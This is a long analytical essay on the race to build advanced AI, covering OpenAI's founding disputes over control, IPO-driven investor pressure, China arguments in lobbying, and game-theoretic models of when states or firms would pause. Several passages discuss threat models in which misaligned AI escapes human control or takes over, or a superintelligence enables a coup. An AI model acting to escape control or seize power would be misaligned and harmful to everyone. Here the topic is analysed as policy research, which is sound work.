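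These are his opponents' recollections, but an email from the time supports part of them. In it, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure under discussion could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that he had shown how much such control mattered to him. They also asked whether "political goals" lay behind Altman's wish to be chief executive, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They told Altman that they didn't understand why he cared so much about the title and that his stated reasons had changed, according to the collection *OpenAI Email Archives*. Altman got the job. The board dismissed him in 2023, but he returned within days. Former board members testified that they had dismissed him partly because he resisted their oversight.

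All of these men said they were afraid of somebody else having the power, and distrust of the people already building AI has repeatedly led others to start new AI companies. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. This is the same reasoning as in Bessent's remarks about China, except that the rival is a Californian company. OpenAI's founders worried that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman then worried that Musk might, and Musk left and later started xAI. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic.

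Someone who wants to keep control from a rival and someone who wants it for himself will both try to build first, but only the former would be satisfied if nobody had control. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they could create another structure in which nobody could become a dictator. If OpenAI's account is right, he refused anything short of full control, so keeping AI out of Hassabis's hands wasn't enough for him. Musk said he was the largest backer and his share should reflect that. A man who wants to be in charge gains little from a rival's promise to slow down, so he would fail the assurance test even if he had no interest in money.

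Altman described the opposite motive to the jury, testifying that OpenAI was started partly because no one person should control artificial general intelligence, "no matter how good their intents are" (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The principle is attractive, but Altman now runs the company himself.

Motives can also overlap so much that nobody could separate them. The investor Vinod Khosla put $50 million into OpenAI when its valuation was $1 billion, and apologized to his own backers for how foolhardy it looked. He told *Fortune* that he invested because the Chinese company Baidu was recruiting engineers near Google's headquarters, and he wanted another Western AI effort so that China wouldn't dominate. He may well mean it, but he also bought in at less than a thousandth of OpenAI's present valuation.

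### Why investors punish delay

Stuart Russell, whom Musk called as an expert witness, told the jury that the economic value of artificial general intelligence is so large that companies have enormous incentives to develop it first, and safety may become "a secondary consideration". His explanation doesn't require anyone to be a bad person. When a lawyer asked whether the same incentives would apply to Musk if his company Tesla were developing such AI, Russell said yes.

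Those incentives grew during 2026. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the range it first proposed. The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) called the offering the largest stock-market debut on record, ahead of that of Musk's SpaceX in June. Further shares and a private sale to chip and cloud companies, including Google and Nvidia, brought the total raised to $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

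This autumn, OpenAI cut the valuation it was seeking. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) described the new round as a bridge to a stock-market listing. In November, the company had reportedly raised $11 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). If Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) is right, by 2 December OpenAI was struggling to complete the round and had put off its listing until 2027.

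| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $1.5 trillion at its listing | $1.25 trillion in its private round |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Latest money raised | $119.5 billion | about $11 billion so far |
| Public share sale | 19 November 2026 | reportedly postponed to 2027 |

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year. Its first public shareholders paid about 22 times that for the prospect of growth. The company had taken in less than $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Anthropic also needs growth to pay for the computing power it has committed to buy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, puts those commitments at roughly $800 billion, almost twelve years of revenue at the present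 rate.

These commitments make it costlier to slow down alone. If a company held back a model and lost customers, its shares would fall and its next share sale would raise less, but it would still have to pay for its data centres. That would leave less money for the safety research the delay was meant to help. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months and that its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its own projections. If investors hesitate over figures like those from a company trying to grow, they are unlikely to be more tolerant of one that misses its targets on purpose.

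A rough calculation separates two parts of this pressure. If a six-month delay only pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six months, and investors discounted the future at 10% a year, it would cost about 5% of the company's value, or $70 billion. If competitors also permanently took a fifth of its future business, that would cost nearly $290 billion more. A slowdown that bound every competitor would prevent the second loss, but executives would still have to justify the first. Shareholders who cared only about their shares would accept the shared delay if it cut the chance of losing everything by about 5 percentage points. I invented the discount rate and the lost fifth, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them: competition creates a large part of the market's pressure, and the size of the potential profits creates the rest.

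Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its most capable models. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it won't slow down alone and that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Six weeks earlier, its chief executive, Amodei, had given AI's growing role in its own development as a reason to slow down. The two positions are consistent if he wants a limit on every company, but on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's business still depends on the process he wants to slow.

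But Anthropic's executives are less helpless than this suggests. Mowshowitz notes that the founders hold a special class of share that lets them run the company more or less indefinitely. Together with the employees, they can even overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to guard the company's mission. Shareholders who dislike a delay can sell, but they can't dismiss the founders. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form meant to stop short-term profit from crowding out its mission, as SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* explains. And it had $131 billion on hand in October. Market pressure is a much better excuse for OpenAI, which needs new money soon, than for Anthropic.

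Anthropic also warned investors about the risks. Its prospectus devoted 93 of 335 pages to them, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors still paid more than Anthropic had first asked, two months after Amodei called for a slowdown. Perhaps they tolerate caution better than the critics think, but more likely they don't expect the slowdown to happen. That would also explain why AI shares fell after the September calls, when a slowdown briefly looked possible.

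### The China argument in Washington

American technology companies warned Congress about China long before they had today's kind of AI to protect. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and argued that the United States would fall behind if it limited innovation in areas such as facial recognition. Transformer, which traces this history, notes that he had jogged in Tiananmen Square two years earlier to court the Chinese government.

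The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, finds that companies and their allies used the same argument about China to oppose a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022, and a broad bill on AI accountability. The institute thinks companies now also use the argument to seek investment, subsidies and favourable rules from the government.

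In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used the argument against an AI safety bill, California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release. The firm paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its head warned that differing state laws would give China an opening.

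The need to beat China can be used to argue for very different policies. In its submission to the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI cited it as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen the copyright rules on training data. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, with at least one in every policy proposal.

In August 2025 Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Brockman is therefore helping to fund an argument that protects his own $30 billion stake in OpenAI. Meta also set up two super PACs.

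This history is damaging because technology companies used nearly the same argument against rules on privacy, antitrust, safety testing and copyright. These issues have little in common except that the companies wanted to win on all of them. Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the same race, each in line with its own commercial interests. Nvidia, which sells chips abroad, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world and calls export controls misguided. Anthropic, which doesn't sell chips and competes with Chinese models, says America wins by keeping the chips at home.

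A self-serving argument can still be true. Chinese companies are much closer to the frontier than they were in 2018, so a claim that was premature then may be true now. Transformer concedes that some of the people who make the claim sincerely believe it. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after he published *Situational Awareness*, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy companies, chips and data centres. The essay could be read as advertising for the fund, but someone who believed its predictions would make the same investments.

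The objection that "China will win" is better judged by how much the rule in question would help China than by whether a lobbyist makes it. By that standard, it is a weak objection to the tests in SB 1047 and a stronger one to a long pause by the United States alone. The objection also depends on Beijing running the same race, which many specialists on China dispute.

### Who would profit from a slowdown

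People who want AI companies to go faster, in turn, accuse those who call for regulation of acting out of self-interest. In the essay that called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI, the investor Marc Andreessen compared chief executives who ask for AI regulation to the bootleggers who supported Prohibition because it was good for business, while Baptists supported it because they thought alcohol wicked. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture in September was a newer version of this argument. The Chinese experts in the *Global Times* applied it to countries, with the United States as the incumbent.

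According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), Anthropic first suggested a coordinated slowdown in June, days after it had confidentially filed to go public. Critics can point to this timing, and they have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by saying how dangerous they are. Rules can also help a large company. A $20 million audit is trivial for a business that takes in $17 billion a quarter but could ruin a start-up. A limit on the speed of development might also preserve the current ranking of companies, with Anthropic near the top.

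The charge that regulation protects incumbents fits some rules much better than others. Licences and paperwork that apply to everyone protect incumbents, but a limit on training the most capable models would restrict incumbents first and leave most start-ups alone. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, yet one of the largest investors in AI start-ups campaigned against it.

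The charge is also too easy to make. Critics can say that a leading company asking for a slowdown wants to protect its lead, that a trailing company asking for one wants time to catch up, and that a company refusing one wants the profits. Since somebody gains from every possible speed, showing that a proposal would benefit its proposer can't tell us whether it is wise. But Anthropic's investors have put up more than a hundred billion dollars in the expectation of rapid growth, and nobody has spent anything like that on a slowdown.

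### Builders who want the cures

Some people building AI are in a hurry because they expect it to cure diseases and end poverty, and they think every month of delay means more deaths. This motive is different from both fear of a rival and love of money. Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders that they started the company largely "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". Brockman told the jury about a partnership that uses AI to speed up research on Alzheimer's disease.

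The desire for cures makes the assurance test less reliable, because someone who wants them as soon as possible may keep racing even if every rival promises to stop.

The desire to save lives justifies less haste the more dangerous AI is. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent one death in a hundred, a six-month delay would mean about 300,000 more deaths, or about 0.004% of everyone alive. Counting lives equally, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everybody by more than 0.004 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent every death from the day it arrived, that threshold would rise only to about 0.4 points. So a builder who cares only about saving lives should want to go fast if he thinks the danger is negligible, or that extra time would do almost nothing to reduce it. Amodei can't easily claim either, since he has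 asked for more time in the belief that it would help.

The hope of cures also explains the speed of the race better than it explains the fight over who leads. A drug for Alzheimer's disease would help patients just as much whether it came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so someone motivated only by the benefits would be nearly as happy for a competent and careful competitor to deliver them. Yet the founders of OpenAI spent much of 2017 arguing about shares, votes and the title of chief executive. They may have believed that the benefits would reach everyone only if the right person was in charge, but they seem to have disagreed about who that was.

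## The case that racing is a mistake even for the selfish

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that developing AI fast benefits whoever does it. People who blame rivals for the speed and people who blame greed both tend to assume that it does. Grace accepts that people are racing, since they say they are and are plainly going fast, but she asks whether the incentives reward it. If chess champions played furiously at an event where every prize was for checkers, they would be playing chess, but they wouldn't be in a chess tournament, and any who wanted a prize would be making a mistake.

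This matters because people use the race to justify going fast despite serious harm to others, and to justify giving up on coordination with rivals they presume will never stop. Both justifications hold only if the incentives really reward speed. Grace compares the situation to several cities, each dragging a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. A city can't learn what is inside its own horse by watching other cities drag theirs in.

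The Trojan horse comparison leaves out the danger each country faces from the others' choices. Soldiers hidden in a horse would sack only the city that let them in, but an AI system that escaped human control could also harm countries that hadn't built one. A country that kept control of its system might use it to conquer the rest. A selfish country therefore has to consider how much safer it would be if it didn't build such a system but its rivals did.

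### What follows if the prize is decisive

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the advocates of racing two assumptions. One is that the first state to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) gains a decisive military advantage. The other is that states understand this and act to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous for the state that does it.

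The first danger is war. To dominate a nuclear power, a state would have to neutralise that power's ability to retaliate. A nuclear power that saw a rival close to building superintelligence would therefore have a reason to attack the data centres first and hope to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the racing state might avoid such an attack. The other power might not have grasped what superintelligence means, but then there is no rival to race against. The racing state might hide its project, but enormous data centres and their electricity supply are hard to hide. Or the other power might expect to win, in which case the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety. Good security increases the danger in one respect, since a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to bomb it.

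The second danger is loss of control. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability. A sudden jump also leaves the least time to learn how to control the new system. If its makers lost control of a system that could defeat any army, it could defeat theirs too.

The third danger is that winning the race could end American democracy, even if the United States raced in the name of democracy. The company, project leader or security officials in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their own country's institutions as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier.

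The argument about war is the weakest of these. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing but give reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed state over an activity that looks harmless. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The claim that an unaware rival gives no reason to race also has a gap, because a government may take no interest in superintelligence while its companies build it as a product.

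The argument about control is harder for advocates of racing to reject, because they already accept its main premise. Aschenbrenner argued that America should move fast because AI would compress years of progress into months. Anyone who expects that has to explain how researchers would keep control of systems that change so fast.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, their name for the assurance game. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state it leaves behind gets 0. With those payoffs, holding back is better for any state that sees more than a one-in-nine chance of its rival doing the same, so they think an agreement could work even if verification is far from perfect. But the threshold is low because of the 10, which they chose to represent their conclusion that racing is terrible for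 everyone.

They also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States refrains. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. Restraint would be the better choice only if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to less than 10%. The case against racing in this example depends on how well an agreement would work, even though the dangers of the race are the same either way.

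### From a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from payoffs that an advocate of racing might accept and revise them in three steps. They intend only the order of the numbers to matter. The last two columns show the greed and fear terms for their figures.

| Argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Greed term | Fear term |
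|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Racing adds danger | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Winning may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Restraint allows cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

For the first step they list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe: misaligned systems, which don't act as their makers intend, could take over; people could misuse obedient ones; a rival could start a preventive war; repeated disruptions could break down society; or people could gradually hand over power to machines. Solving alignment would directly remove only the first. Racing also makes safety research less effective. A test that finds a model dangerous is of little use to a developer that can't stop without falling behind, and if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

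Advocates of racing reply that alignment research needs more capable models, so slowing down would slow safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that this may be true of technical work. But better models don't speed up legislatures, treaties or public debate, and several of the five dangers need that kind of response.

The second step is that a country may need to be many generations of AI ahead to dominate the others. A lead that large is hard to keep when rivals can steal models. The third is that states that hold back can work together on safety, which makes mutual restraint more valuable than winning alone.

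Most of the result depends on that third step. Before it, a state that knows its rival will hold back is indifferent between racing and holding back, but afterwards the state clearly prefers to hold back. The extra two points represent the benefits of cooperation, though, and two states that merely stopped building wouldn't get them automatically.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is in nobody's self-interest, but the fear term stays positive throughout their argument. In their final table, a state whose rival is determined to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. They decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They consider that certainty unrealistic, since a state that races makes its rival more likely to race. This is a good argument against starting a race, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks the rival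 has already decided to race.

### A model of two states and a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, work out how bad a catastrophe would have to be before a selfish state preferred a moratorium. They are not disinterested, since two of them have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Dung is a co-author here too, so the paper is not entirely independent of the other critics.

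One model of the race has two players, a frontrunner state and a laggard. Each chooses once whether to race or pause for safety, and then one of them builds superintelligence. A state that wins safely gets 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control, both states get −*C*. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the model and published by KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, contrasts this shared loss with the atomic bomb, which endangered its target when it worked as designed, whereas a superintelligence could work and still endanger the people who built it.

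In this model, a winner that paused never loses control, while a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing it, which the researchers base on surveys of AI experts. But racing also improves a state's chance of winning. Let *P* be a state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If it races while its rival pauses, its odds of winning, *P*/(1 − *P*), are multiplied by e^*B*, where *B* = 0.15/σ. The researchers describe σ as uncertainty about the technology, and a larger σ reduces the advantage of speed. At σ = 0.1, an evenly matched state that races alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

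Comparing the expected payoffs gives two thresholds. Against a rival that pauses, a state does better by pausing if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *P*)(1 − e^−*B*)/0.15 − 1.

Against a rival that races, it does better by pausing if

*C* ≥ 0.85*W*(1 − *P*)(e^*B* − 1)/0.15 − 1.

For two evenly matched states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The table gives one state's expected payoffs on either side of them, scaled so that a safe win is worth 100.

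| One state's expected payoff | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| It races alone | 57.2 | 32.7 | −53.1 |
| It pauses alone | 6.0 | −18.5 | −104.4 |
| Both race | 27.5 | −2.5 | −107.5 |

At *C* = 1 the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. At *C* = 3 they are in an assurance game, and each does better by pausing if it is at least 48% sure that the other will pause. At *C* = 10 each should pause even if the other races. Roussel and colleagues call the three situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony.

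They find a fourth, Subversion, when one state is well ahead. Suppose the frontrunner would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice, and *C* = 2. The frontrunner should pause even though the laggard races, because it still has a 67% chance of winning and avoids most of the danger. The laggard should race because it has little to lose.

The thresholds fall quickly if winning or speed matters less. With *W* at 0.7, they drop to 0.8 and 5.9. With *W* back at 1 and σ at 0.2, they drop to 0.8 and 2.2. Assuming that a pause is perfectly safe is unrealistic, but relaxing that assumption doesn't change much. If a pause left a 5% risk, two evenly matched states could still sustain a mutual pause from about *C* = 2.

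When the winner takes everything, defeat is worth 0 and victory 1. *C* then measures how much worse a catastrophe would be than defeat, relative to the gap between defeat and victory. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could return in an AI race. Someone who believed the slogan would put *C* below zero and race at any level of risk. For someone who thinks human extinction would be many times worse than Chinese dominance, *C* is easily above 3.

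The "moratorium" in the model also only slows the race, because one state always ends up with superintelligence even if both pause. A state that agrees to a pause therefore still has an even chance of losing. In Katzke and Futerman's game, mutual restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, and a state can prefer that outcome even if it thinks defeat and extinction equally bad. A selfish state would thus find it easier to accept a real halt than a slower race, provided it could trust the halt to last.

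Roussel and colleagues list other limits, including the single choice and the treatment of each country as one actor with no elections or factions. They think the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite open letters, polls and new government institutes. These are evidence of concern, but they don't show that any government has passed a threshold. The KU Leuven essay concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to benefit from racing.

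### Does a shared danger deter anyone?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a danger everyone shares gives nobody a reason to wait. Suppose two states are on the point of deploying a powerful system. The system is worth *V*, it is safe with probability π, deploying it costs *I*, and a catastrophe costs each state *D*. The state that deploys second gets a share *S* of the value. The expected payoffs are:

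- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. If *S* is below one half, leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is. A state may therefore deploy even if it expects to end up worse off than if no state had deployed. Tan calls these cases the "suicide region". In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that doesn't strike can expect to avoid the war.

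The algebra is right, but both lines assume that somebody is about to deploy. If a state's restraint would lead its rival to wait too, the alternative to leading is that nobody deploys, and *D* counts in full. Tan acknowledges that models of the decision before a race begins can give different results. By Tan's account, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the think tank RAND, finds that cooperation can be stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

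Tan assumes that a second racer adds no danger beyond what the first creates. The danger then leaves the fear term unchanged, so no catastrophe, however large, would make a state hold back while the other races. The danger still reduces the greed term, so the two states can still be in an assurance game. Whether a second racer adds danger is partly a factual question. A second racer would add a good deal if competition made both sides cut their testing.

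### Racing because of a disagreement

In all these models, both sides know how large the risk is. In reality, the people in charge disagree widely about it. Amodei and Musk have each put the chance of an AI disaster at 10% or more. Altman has said only that it is "not zero", and Hassabis that it is probably not negligible. Trump talks as if it were close to zero. Researchers are no closer to agreement. In surveys cited by Roussel and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of them put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

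A leader who thinks the risk is low can race without reasoning badly. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with evenly matched states and the speed advantage held fixed, a mutual pause is stable once *C* reaches 1.6 if both sides think racing carries a 15% risk. If they think the risk is 5%, *C* must reach 6.8, and at 1% it must reach 38.

Disagreement about risk can start a race even between two states with identical aims, neither greedier than the other. Suppose both put *C* at 3, but one believes the risk is 15% and the other 5%. The worried state would pause if it trusted its rival to do so. The optimistic state expects 50 from a mutual pause and about 65 from racing alone, so it races. The worried state can predict this, and it would pause against a racer only if *C* were at least 8.9, so it races too.

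Katzke and Futerman think states that knew each other to be rational would hardly need to enforce an agreement. These two are both rational, but they would need enforcement because the optimist would cheat on an agreement that didn't punish cheating. It would still gain from one that bound both sides, since it expects only about 33 if both race. Evidence could also solve the problem by convincing the optimist that the risk was about 10%, because it would then want to pause whenever its rival did.

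When more developers compete, the most optimistic one tends to set the pace, a problem that Rendall and colleagues discuss as the "unilateralist's curse". If five developers independently judged whether a system was safe enough to build, and each had a 20% chance of wrongly deciding that it was, there would be a 67% chance that at least one would go ahead.

Low estimates of the risk can't explain why Amodei and Musk keep building. According to The Cairo Review, Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Tan suggests that builders like these disagree with their rivals about whose AI would be safer. If a developer believes its own system would be safe with probability π₁ and its rival's with a lower probability π₂, going first is worth an extra *D*(π₁ − π₂) to it, where *D* is the loss from a catastrophe. Tan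 calls this extra value the "saviour premium". Suppose a developer thinks its own system is 95% safe and its rival's 85%, and that a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as the prize is good. The premium is then as large as the prize itself. Every developer can believe its own system is the safer one, though they can't all be right, and the more they fear a catastrophe, the faster they want to go.

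Sharing safety methods would reduce that premium, because the premium depends on the difference in safety between the two systems, not on how safe either one is. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state gains from a rival losing control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A developer that thinks its rivals are careless could likewise give them its best safety techniques without waiting for an agreement. If the rivals adopted them, the developer would have less reason to insist on being first.

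## When profit-seeking firms race and when they hold back

Economists who model the AI race usually assume that each company cares only about its own profit. Such a company still has a reason to avoid a catastrophe, which would end its profits too. Whether that reason is strong enough to slow it down depends on what it gains from speed and how much it can observe about its rivals.

### Skill, shortcuts and information

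*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models of this kind. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of precaution *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of skill minus precaution builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

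A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the loser as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when the parameter *μ* is large, but a weak team can overtake a strong one by cutting corners when *μ* is small.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, even its own. If one of *n* teams reduces its precautions by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. The cost is that its AI becomes less safe by *ε*, which matters only if it wins, and it does that one time in *n*. The gain and the cost balance at

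*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions, while a greater role for skill means more.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1:

| Teams | Importance of skill (*μ*) | No team knows any skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
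|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand. A team that doesn't know gets only a slightly better chance of winning from a small cut in precautions, while a team that knows a rival is right behind it also knows that a small cut could decide the race. With full information and enmity of 1, a leader whose skill exceeds the runner-up's by 0.3 takes precautions of only 0.3, so its AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. The runner-up could then draw level only by abandoning all precautions, which would make a disaster certain, so it has nothing to gain by trying.

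This result does not always hold. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 42% when everyone knows everything and 56% when each team knows only its own skill, although complete ignorance is still the safest. The model also assumes that the team with even the smallest lead is certain to win and that only the winner's precautions matter. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, by Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, allows luck to affect who wins. Teams that can see each other's skill may then discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners. In this model, public knowledge is safer overall than private knowledge unless small leads are highly decisive.

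Another limit, which matters more for companies, is that each team in the model chooses its precautions only once, so it can't use what it learns about a rival to respond to the rival's actions. Real companies train new AI models every few months and can change course.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let firms respond to each other all the time. They wrote the paper shortly after Amodei's September essay, and ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow to a safe pace without a government making them. The model works like this:

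1. At every moment each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (flat out). Its capability is the total of its past speeds.
2. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate *g*, somewhere between 0 and 1. It stands for the progress of alignment research and of institutions, and the firms can't change it.
3. While the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold, nothing can go wrong. Above it, a disaster strikes at a hazard *h* and permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever of them crossed the line.
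4. A firm's profit grows at a rate *a* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *b* with its rival's.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard rises as capability gets further ahead of safety. Assuming a constant hazard instead makes the algebra short enough to do here.

"Pacing" means that both firms advance along the threshold at speed *g*. Each firm's profit then grows at *g*(*a* − *b*) a year. An income that grows at rate *k*, for an owner who discounts the future at rate *r*, is worth 1/(*r* − *k*) times its present level. So pacing is worth

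1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)).

If both firms race, profits grow faster, at *a* − *b*, but they may end at any time. A hazard lowers the value of future income exactly as a higher discount rate would, so racing is worth

1/(*r* + *h* − (*a* − *b*)).

Pacing is at least as good for both firms when its denominator is no larger. The discount rate cancels, which leaves

*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing together. They want to slow if the hazard they avoid is at least that large. Suppose safety advances at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5), *a* − *b* is 0.10 and the discount rate is 0.15. The firms then want to slow if the hazard is at least 0.05. Pacing is worth 10 times current annual profits, while racing is worth 14.3 times at a hazard of 0.02 and 7.7 times at a hazard of 0.08.

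The first of those cases suggests that an agreement within the industry may not be enough. A hazard of 0.02 a year adds up to an 18% chance of disaster within ten years, yet two firms that could sign a binding contract would still choose to race. Competition isn't forcing them to race against their wishes. They count only their own lost profits, not the losses to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that bore some of those other losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

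### From a shared preference to an equilibrium

The inequality shows which outcome the firms would choose together. But each firm chooses its own speed, so an outcome lasts only if neither firm can do better by changing its speed alone. Economists call such an outcome an equilibrium.

Pacing meets that condition whenever both firms prefer it to racing, as long as each can see immediately what the other is doing. If one speeds up, the other follows, so the first never gains a worthwhile lead and greed gives it no reason to race.

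The fear term can remain. A firm that slows while its rival races gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*a*, compared with (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) when both slow, because the rival's progress keeps taking its business. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*a*. With *a* at 0.20, *b* at 0.10 and the other numbers as before, this threshold is 0.10.

| Hazard per year | Pacing is worth | Racing is worth | What can last |
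|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | Only racing |
| 0.08 | 10 | 7.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.12 | 10 | 5.9 | Only pacing |

The middle row is an assurance game, much like the "Trust" case in Roussel and colleagues' model of two states. The range of hazards that produces this game is (1 − *g*)*b* wide, so it grows with the damage that each firm's progress does to the other's profits. Two companies selling nearly the same product to the same customers could therefore be stuck in a race that both dislike across a wide range of hazards, while two companies with separate markets rarely would be.

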